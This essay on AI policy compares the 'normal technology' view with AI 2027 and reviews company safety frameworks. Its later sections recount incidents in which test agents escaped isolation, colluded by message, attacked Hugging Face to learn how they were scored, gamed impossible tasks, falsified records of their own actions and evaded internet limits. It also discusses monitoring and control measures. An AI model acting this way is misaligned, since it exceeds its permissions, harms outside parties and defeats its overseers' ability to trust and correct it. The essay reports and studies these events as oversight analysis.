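In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three processes that people often treat as one. Invention produces new AI methods, such as language models. Innovation turns these methods into products. Adoption happens when a person or organisation decides to use a product. Each process moves at its own speed, and a technology transforms an economy only after all three have happened.

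They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most serious. For example, they say, many American hospitals bought a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested the tool, it missed two-thirds of the cases and produced many false alarms. Experiences like this make hospitals careful. Organisations also have to change before a new technology helps them much. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had rearranged their whole factories around electric power, which took decades.

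Faster invention shortens this process very little. If a method takes one year to invent, three years to turn into a product and 20 years to spread, making invention ten times as fast reduces the total from 24 years to 23.1. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, conclude that people need not worry so much about the speed of invention, because "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." For the same reason, they deny that AGI is a milestone. *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, states, "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts".

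*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes six of these claims, beginning with slow adoption. The project's own scenario, *AI 2027*, points to the weakest place in the normal-technology argument. A company that uses AI to do AI research does not have to persuade a hospital or wait for a factory to move its machines. It is both inventor and customer, so the slowest of the three speeds does not apply to it.

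Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a more capable system would still need real-world data to become good at real work, and people's permission to do much of it. These requirements would slow an AI that people had to choose to use, but they are less reassuring about one that could gain access without permission, for example by breaking into computers. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself without people.

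### Why they prefer resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can foresee what AI will do to society well enough to prevent the harm in advance. Forecasters expected AI to swing elections, which has not happened, and few expected chatbots to feed people's delusions. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. It was strikingly accurate about the technology but, as he has accepted, generally wrong about its social effects. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want, as Wildavsky did, a society that can respond well to trouble it did not predict.

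"AI as Normal Technology" argues that drastic controls would make society less resilient. Restricting advanced AI to a few licensed companies would concentrate power in them, and a flaw in one widely used system would affect everyone at once. Fewer outsiders would be able to study the systems or build defences with them. The paper favours putting defences where an attack would arrive. Email services, for instance, can block fraudulent messages no matter which AI wrote them.

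A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, takes the argument to imply that preparations made today for a distant superintelligence would probably have the wrong target. The reviewer also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor oppose only what they see as excessive safety laws, such as the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, and not laws against discrimination, misinformation or other current harms.

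Aguirre also worries about concentrated power, but he expects AGI itself to cause it, by serving its owner or taking power for itself. Even in the happier ending of *AI 2027*, a few people control everything. A ban would need strong authorities to enforce it, so both proposals risk concentrating power. Those authorities are the larger worry if AI remains a tool. But if one system could outthink every government, it is hard to see how a society of many competing companies would keep power dispersed for long.

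### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into another company's computers, and other incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic became public. Nobody had released these systems to customers, which was hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's theory that the risks arise when AI is deployed. In September, they reassessed the theory in a long essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

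They admitted three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities are, so they did not expect it to become good at hacking so quickly while remaining poor at other things.

The second mistake seems the most serious, because much of their optimism depends on organisations being careful when errors have serious consequences. They can still argue that a hospital, which has to protect its patients and avoid lawsuits, will be more careful than an AI company in a race. This is plausible, but AI companies will be the first to have access to any dangerous new ability.

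They also claimed a success for their theory, which implies that dangerous behaviour will appear gradually, through small failures that people can learn from. The agents had misbehaved while they were still far from able to do serious damage and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reaction was fierce. They left open whether companies would change, which they called a test of their framework.

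The incidents support them on this point, since a secret takeover by the first AI able to attempt one would have looked very different. But people can discover only the misbehaviour that agents fail to hide. A drop in clumsy incidents after a period with many could mean that companies had fixed the problem or that agents had become better at hiding it.

Narayanan and Kapoor still mainly recommend specific defences against specific dangers, beginning with cyberattacks. They also want companies to be legally liable for what their AI agents do. They want more investment in controlling agents from the outside, which they think would achieve more than spending the same money on alignment.

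### A joint statement

The two groups had already found that they agreed on more than their readers assumed. At a workshop in July 2025, members of both looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. That November, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with Narayanan, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini.

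The two sides agreed that AI is a normal technology until it reaches "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people. If strong AGI arrived within ten years, they agreed, that would not be normal at all. They thought it probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* side only barely agreed. They also thought that AI might soon match experts on nearly all existing benchmarks but still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

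Both groups regarded alignment as unsolved and wanted people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current AI control of nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. They supported independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise inside governments, and thought rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous.

Only part of the statement is out of date. By late 2026 the *AI 2027* team no longer thought that strong AGI would probably arrive in 2029 or later, but the policies were chosen because they do not depend on that date.

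### Does AGI distract from present harms?

Other critics object to the attention AGI receives. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decisions, argues that warnings about future superintelligence distract from existing harm, such as discrimination by systems that screen job applicants or welfare claims. In its view, this benefits AI companies, which can claim to protect people from a distant danger while avoiding questions about the products they sell now.

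The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants were randomly assigned to read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, and then rated how much various dangers worried them. The headlines about catastrophe increased worry about catastrophe without reducing worry about immediate harms. Participants were also already considerably more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

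This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry to share out. But a survey respondent can worry about a second danger without giving anything up, whereas legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money. Reading a few headlines is also different from following years of news coverage. The experiments did not measure whether laws against biased hiring software stall when laws about extinction advance, or whether donors to AI safety would otherwise have paid for work on discrimination, and either would be a closer test.

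Whether the two causes compete probably depends on the policy. Independent auditors can check for both racial bias and dangerous abilities, and whistleblowers can report either. A treaty limiting training runs could take diplomats years to negotiate, and it would not help someone whose welfare claim was rejected by an old, simple program.

### Catastrophe without a sudden takeover

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, questions the division between present harms and existential risk in *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025). A decisive catastrophe is sudden, as when a superintelligence seizes control. An accumulative catastrophe builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, loss of trust and economic disruption. A society can survive each of these harms, but together they weaken it until it collapses under a shock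 it could once have absorbed.

If she is right, work on present harms also reduces existential risk, and it matters much less whether one distracts from the other. Her argument is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because the harms she lists erode resilience. A country whose citizens no longer trust any source of news will respond badly to the next emergency, even if its engineers have built many defences.

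Her claim that the collapse would be existential is harder to defend. Societies have survived long periods of propaganda, surveillance and economic ruin, and many that collapsed later recovered. An accumulative catastrophe would have to affect most of the world and prevent recovery, and it is not obvious how the harms on her list would do that. But these harms are far easier to observe than a superintelligence's goals, so people could find out whether they were getting worse.

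Michael Nielsen, a physicist who co-wrote the standard textbook on quantum computing, has a different reason for doubting that alignment is enough. In *ASI existential risk: Reconsidering Alignment as a Goal* (2025), he argues that the underlying danger is powerful knowledge:

1. A deep understanding of nature gives people power to do harm as well as good. Physicists who understood the atom could build reactors and bombs.
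2. Superintelligence would greatly speed up the discovery of such knowledge.
3. Some of it might make mass destruction cheap and easy, like a simple recipe for a deadly virus.
4. An aligned AI would do what its users wanted, and some users would want the recipe.

He adds that alignment makes AI more pleasant and reliable, which attracts customers and investment and brings the dangerous knowledge sooner. The technique that made language models follow instructions also made ChatGPT a successful product.

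A well-aligned AI would refuse to help a murderer and could help everyone else build defences, but this would be enough only if every powerful system refused, including stolen ones and those whose owners have removed the safeguards, and if defences are possible. Nobody knows whether the third step is true, the question Bostrom raised with his urn. Nielsen's argument also applies to Aguirre's Tool AI, because a narrow system that designs proteins could discover something dangerous without any goals of its own. Aguirre partly accepts this, since he wants strict limits on which tools companies may release to the public.

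### Which measures survive being wrong

A government can compare policies by asking how each would turn out if its own expectations were mistaken.

| Measure | If superintelligence is near | If AI is normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Useful | Useful |
| Technical experts in government | Useful | Useful |
| Keeping AI out of control of weapons and other critical systems | Useful, but a superintelligence might get round it | Useful |
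| Stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics | Useful, but probably not enough | The main protection |
| An international limit on training runs | Possibly essential | Costly, and likely to concentrate power |
| Letting anyone download and modify the most powerful models | Possibly disastrous | Often good for competition and defence |
| Relying on gradual correction after things go wrong | Possibly fatal | The right approach |

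The first four measures make sense to both groups, though the groups would expect different results from them. Defences against engineered viruses would also reduce the danger from the knowledge that worries Nielsen, and from pandemics unrelated to AI. The last three measures are right under only one of the proposals, so choosing among them requires judging which future is more likely and how much worse one mistake would be than the other.

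Preparing for a treaty has fewer downsides than signing one. If governments registered large clusters of chips and worked out how to inspect them, they could later limit training runs within months instead of years. If AI turned out to be normal technology, they would have spent some money and intruded on some companies. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that an authority with such powers tends to find a use for them. That is a reason to let the powers expire unless legislatures renew them.

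Governments could also pay for better evidence. The two groups disagree most about how far AI can speed up its own development, and AI companies already hold much of the relevant data. Little of it reaches anyone else. In the METR study, for example, the company under study decided what readers could see. A law could require AI companies to give government experts regular figures on how much of their research AI does and how fast their models improve, with trade secrets kept confidential. Both groups have asked for more openness of this kind, and it would be useful whichever group is right.

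## AI companies' advance commitments and the incidents of 2026

Governments have begun to require AI developers to publish rules for managing catastrophic risk, but the companies still write most of those rules themselves. A safety framework is an AI company's published commitment to take specified measures when its models reach specified levels of dangerous capability. Before it has a valuable model waiting for release, the company decides what counts as dangerous and what measures must then be in place. Kent similarly wanted physicists to agree on limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment.

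### Two frameworks

Anthropic published the first well-known framework in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later described its principle as an "if-then" commitment. If a model's knowledge of biology could help someone make dangerous weapons, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. It called these safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). If its models improved faster than its safeguards, the original policy required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

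Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. They included classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for material about weapons.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It rates a model High if the model makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal. For a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

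OpenAI chose its categories partly because the harm would be immediate or irreparable, and learning from accidents fails in such cases. But the framework leaves the final decision to the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. An internal safety group gives advice, but the executive can act without it, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. One critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked.

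Both companies left the highest levels mostly blank. Anthropic described ASL-3 in detail but not ASL-4, and OpenAI promised to halt until it had written the missing standard. This was understandable, since nobody in 2023 or 2025 knew what a much more capable model would require. But it meant that each company would have to write its hardest rule later, when it had a model to sell and rivals close behind, which was the situation that deciding in advance was meant to avoid.

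### Anthropic drops the pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the policy's most significant update yet. The company now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress toward them. It also promises to report on the risks from its models every three to six months, and outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances.

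Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but passing did not show that they could help someone make a weapon. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials finish. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped. Finally, no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was not yet possible.

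In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also mentioned "heightened competition". An invented example shows why rivals matter. Suppose that a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and that each of two rivals has a 3% chance. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - 0.99 \times 0.97^2 \approx 6.9\%$$

If the careful company stops, the chance of a catastrophe falls to 5.9%. But if its rivals then rush to win its customers, and this raises each rival's chance of causing a catastrophe to 3.5%, the total returns to 6.9%. A lone pause is therefore worthwhile unless it makes the rivals noticeably more dangerous. The company must also be right that it is the careful one, and the founders of several AI companies have believed this about their own company.

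Critics focused more on what had happened to the old promise than on whether the new policy was sensible. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer saw any value in such commitments from any AI company. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change on LessWrong, concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it was making commitments it could not later abandon. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had explicitly said this more than a dozen times.

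Anthropic can fairly answer that it changed the rule openly, before reaching the levels at which it could no longer comply. It had also introduced the ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that its models required them. But when the company wrote the policy, it already expected that it might not be able to meet the later requirements alone. The pledge to pause mattered most in that situation, and Anthropic withdrew it as the situation approached. The critics seem right that outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can cancel when it becomes hard to keep.

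### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI's framework depended on tests to show how dangerous a model was, but in July 2026 one of those tests itself caused damage. OpenAI was measuring how well two models, including an internal research model it did not intend to release, could attack computer systems. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards because it would learn little about the abilities of a model that refused to attack anything. To keep the tests safe, the company relied on isolating the AI agents, which were supposed to have no access to the internet and no contact with one another.

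They got past both barriers and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. They accessed parts of its working systems and copied some private code. According to OpenAI's August technical report, people had noticed signs of trouble well before the break-in.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and some forbidden internet access | In early July the leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the messages |
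| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to a cyberattack test | The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
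| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its own tests with the attack | OpenAI informed Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

Agents had reached the internet by 8 July and did most of the damage between 11 and 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes how Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face's chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

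Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. They looked for another way to get a passing score, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring worked. Some risked their own scores to gather information for the others.

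The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Many also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

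METR's investigation covered the agents' behaviour but not OpenAI's handling of the incident, and OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public. METR reported that, apart from the removals it noted, OpenAI had taken out nothing important to the investigation's conclusions. The researchers also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as American air accident investigators.

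OpenAI blamed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. This resembles one of Perrow's normal accidents, in which ordinary faults combine in a way nobody planned for. But staff saw several of those faults separately and let the testing continue or resume, so that description is too generous to the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

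OpenAI switched off the safeguards that would have blocked an attack because it needed to measure the model's real abilities, but that doesn't explain why nobody was watching closely enough. OpenAI later ran its standard automatic reviewer on records from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. It then designed a follow-up test with its safeguards running but set only to observe. A similar arrangement in July could have raised the alarm without spoiling the measurement.

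### What the framework required for Astra

In early August, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6 Astra, which had no part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level. In one assessment, Astra broke out of a well-protected web browser by combining previously unknown flaws.

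The framework therefore required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI then needed to have safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk, both during development and before release. It delayed parts of the work and kept much of it on hold until it could move to more secure systems, but some training and testing continued. OpenAI then judged its safeguards sufficient and released Astra two days after the announcement. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions.

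OpenAI can argue that it followed its rule because it specified the missing safeguards in August, when it introduced stricter isolation and monitoring, and development could continue wherever those were in place. But the company had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and on 18 August it was still promising a revision. In effect, it wrote the standard when Astra already needed to meet it, and then judged whether Astra had passed. The restrictions were real, but outsiders had no earlier standard to check them against.

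OpenAI did publish some evidence. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyberattack work, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had refused 59%. A determined attacker can keep trying, though. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one got past Astra's refusals would be

$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 59\%$$

Real attempts are not independent, but the figure shows why OpenAI needs the defences it has beyond refusals, including classifiers and the power to close accounts.

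OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its job. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of tests. If a model never misbehaves in $n$ independent tests, we can rule out only rates above about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After 300 clean tests the true rate could still be 1%, or about 100 attempts in 10,000 runs. Even rare attempts can matter, because in July a single agent set up the message board that about 1,200 came to use.

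### Pauses, a pledge and an accord

After the attack, OpenAI shut down the research model responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted that run ten days later, after introducing new security rules.

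OpenAI also changed how it monitors its models. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it now alerts several teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June and July, OpenAI had taken more than three weeks to stop the tests after an alert about them. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work it covers, a considerable amount for a company short of computing power.

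On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had evaded restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused work again, stopping all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

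The next day six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

In November Mowshowitz listed the new models Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol from OpenAI, and Gemini 4 Neon from Google. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever formally ended its September pause, but it released the next version of Astra within about two months of shelving the previous one.

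### Evaluators inside the companies

METR researchers had already worked inside Anthropic that autumn. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the people and systems controlling them. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

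In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. Altman had said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees, but OpenAI gives each group only the access it needs for an agreed assessment. OpenAI also presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, without mentioning the stronger September pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to full access, and it may, but a company that chooses the subject of an investigation can avoid the questions it least wants answered.

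Others may ask those questions in court. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

### Did the commitments work?

One can read these events as a success. Companies that were competing fiercely stopped valuable work more than once, strengthened their safeguards and gave up a planned release. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop better defences against weapons misuse, and thinks the policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. OpenAI gave two reasons for its August pause, the attack and the evidence that Astra might be Critical, and the second came directly from its framework. Without a threshold, the company could have described Astra's hacking ability as just a product improvement.

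The less favourable reading is that the companies set their rules aside when following them became inconvenient, and stopped mainly after something had gone wrong. Anthropic withdrew its pledge before it had to pause. OpenAI let its tests continue after the June alert, and the longest interruptions followed the attack and the September breach. It also became unclear who was responsible for OpenAI's framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July, which the company disputes.

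OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence for the first reading, because the company acted on its own test results before customers had the model. But no published threshold is known to have required it. The decision also followed a summer of embarrassing incidents, when another would have been especially damaging. The frameworks seem to have helped the companies notice danger and explain their delays, while failures did more to make them stop.

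AI companies learned by trial and error in 2026, and this worked because the failures were small enough to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor find that somewhat encouraging. But this success is less reassuring about dangers that arrive without a small failure first, which safety frameworks were supposed to cover. The companies also didn't give up very much. OpenAI's August pause lasted two weeks, compared with about seven months for the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA.

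### When safety makes a fall worse

There is also an argument that working safeguards can increase the danger. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a philosophy paper subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. A few feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a broken ankle into a fatal accident. They apply the same reasoning to AI:

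1. A serious safety failure will happen sooner or later.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle and want anyone who rejects the conclusion to identify the faulty premise.

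Some arithmetic shows when the argument works. Suppose that a failure this year would do one unit of damage, that the damage grows by a factor of $g$ each year, and that the chance of a first failure is $h$ in every year that begins without one. The expected damage from the first failure is

$$D = h + h(1-h)g + h(1-h)^2g^2 + \dots = \frac{h}{1-(1-h)g}$$

provided that $(1-h)g$ is below 1. If damage grows by 20% a year, a 50% yearly chance of failure gives an expected damage of 1.25. Halving that chance to 25% doubles the expected damage to 2.5. On these assumptions, the philosophers are right.

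But the assumptions leave no way for the danger to end. Suppose that after each year without a failure there is a chance $s$ that people find a lasting solution, after which no failure happens. The formula becomes

$$D = \frac{h}{1-(1-h)(1-s)g}$$

| Yearly chance of a lasting solution | Expected damage if failure is 50% likely each year | Expected damage if failure is 25% likely each year |
|---|---|---|
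| 0% | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.32 |
| 30% | 0.86 | 0.68 |

Making failure less likely now reduces the expected damage if the yearly chance of a solution is above one in six. At one in six, $(1-s)g$ equals 1 and safety work makes no difference to the expected damage. Below that, delay still increases it. The dispute is therefore about whether people can use the extra time well enough to outweigh the growth in damage.

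Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI can be kept safe permanently. They argue that safety depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Near-perfect safety also requires precision, whereas careless use of a powerful system is enough to do damage. If AI itself helps with safety, its protective and destructive abilities may stay roughly equal for a while, but one bad fluctuation at a high level of power would be disastrous. These are good reasons to doubt that engineers alone will find a permanent solution, but weaker reasons to doubt that people could stop AI from becoming more powerful. An agreement to keep AI below a certain level of power would limit the possible damage without requiring perfect engineering, and Cappelen and colleagues list bans on some AI research among the policies their argument might support.

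They also consider the reply that people might limit the harm from a disaster instead of preventing it, as Wildavsky would have recommended. The philosophers answer that undoing widespread harm takes far more precision than causing it, but concede that some measures do both, like handles fixed to a rock face that make a climber less likely to fall and offer something to grab during a fall. Better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics seem to be such measures. Another reply is that AI's benefits might outweigh a final disaster, which they consider too speculative to rely on.

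Another reply is that people learn from failures. The paper's answer is that if safety makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse for the same reason. This doesn't follow if the climber learns between falls. The attack on Hugging Face was far below the paper's threshold for a failure, which is at least 10,000 deaths, yet it led to better monitoring, stricter isolation and outside evaluators. The paper's own argument implies that an early, minor failure can be valuable.

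An incident can be valuable only if somebody notices it and finds out why it happened. Monitoring and independent investigation help people do both while AI is still relatively weak, so the third premise applies poorly to them. It applies better to safeguards that make a powerful model acceptable to release. OpenAI's tests and restrictions allowed it to sell a model that it might otherwise have had to hold back, much as chalk lets the climber continue. But withholding such safeguards would keep AI relatively weak only if companies then stopped advancing it, and in a race some would probably continue without them.

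### How the commitments held up

OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to get past isolation and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. Its staff saw early signs of that behaviour about six weeks before the attack, but the company still did not secure its tests in time.

Estimating the size of the danger proved harder. OpenAI overestimated its isolation, and Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed its threshold for biological weapons. Nobody knows whether Astra's safeguards have reduced the risk enough, because the company that sells Astra made that judgment, and a modest number of tests would not reveal the rare failures that matter most.

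The estimates changed what the companies did. Anthropic added defences against weapons misuse before it was sure it needed them, and OpenAI delayed Astra and restricted its most dangerous functions. But OpenAI made the larger changes to its testing only after its agents had attacked another company.

The companies kept to some decisions that required moderate sacrifices. OpenAI accepted delays, paid for more monitoring and gave up one release. But Anthropic dropped the one clear promise to stop for as long as necessary when competition grew and governments failed to act. By November 2026 both companies had newer models on sale, and the signatories of the White House accord had not yet had to choose between keeping to it and falling behind a rival.
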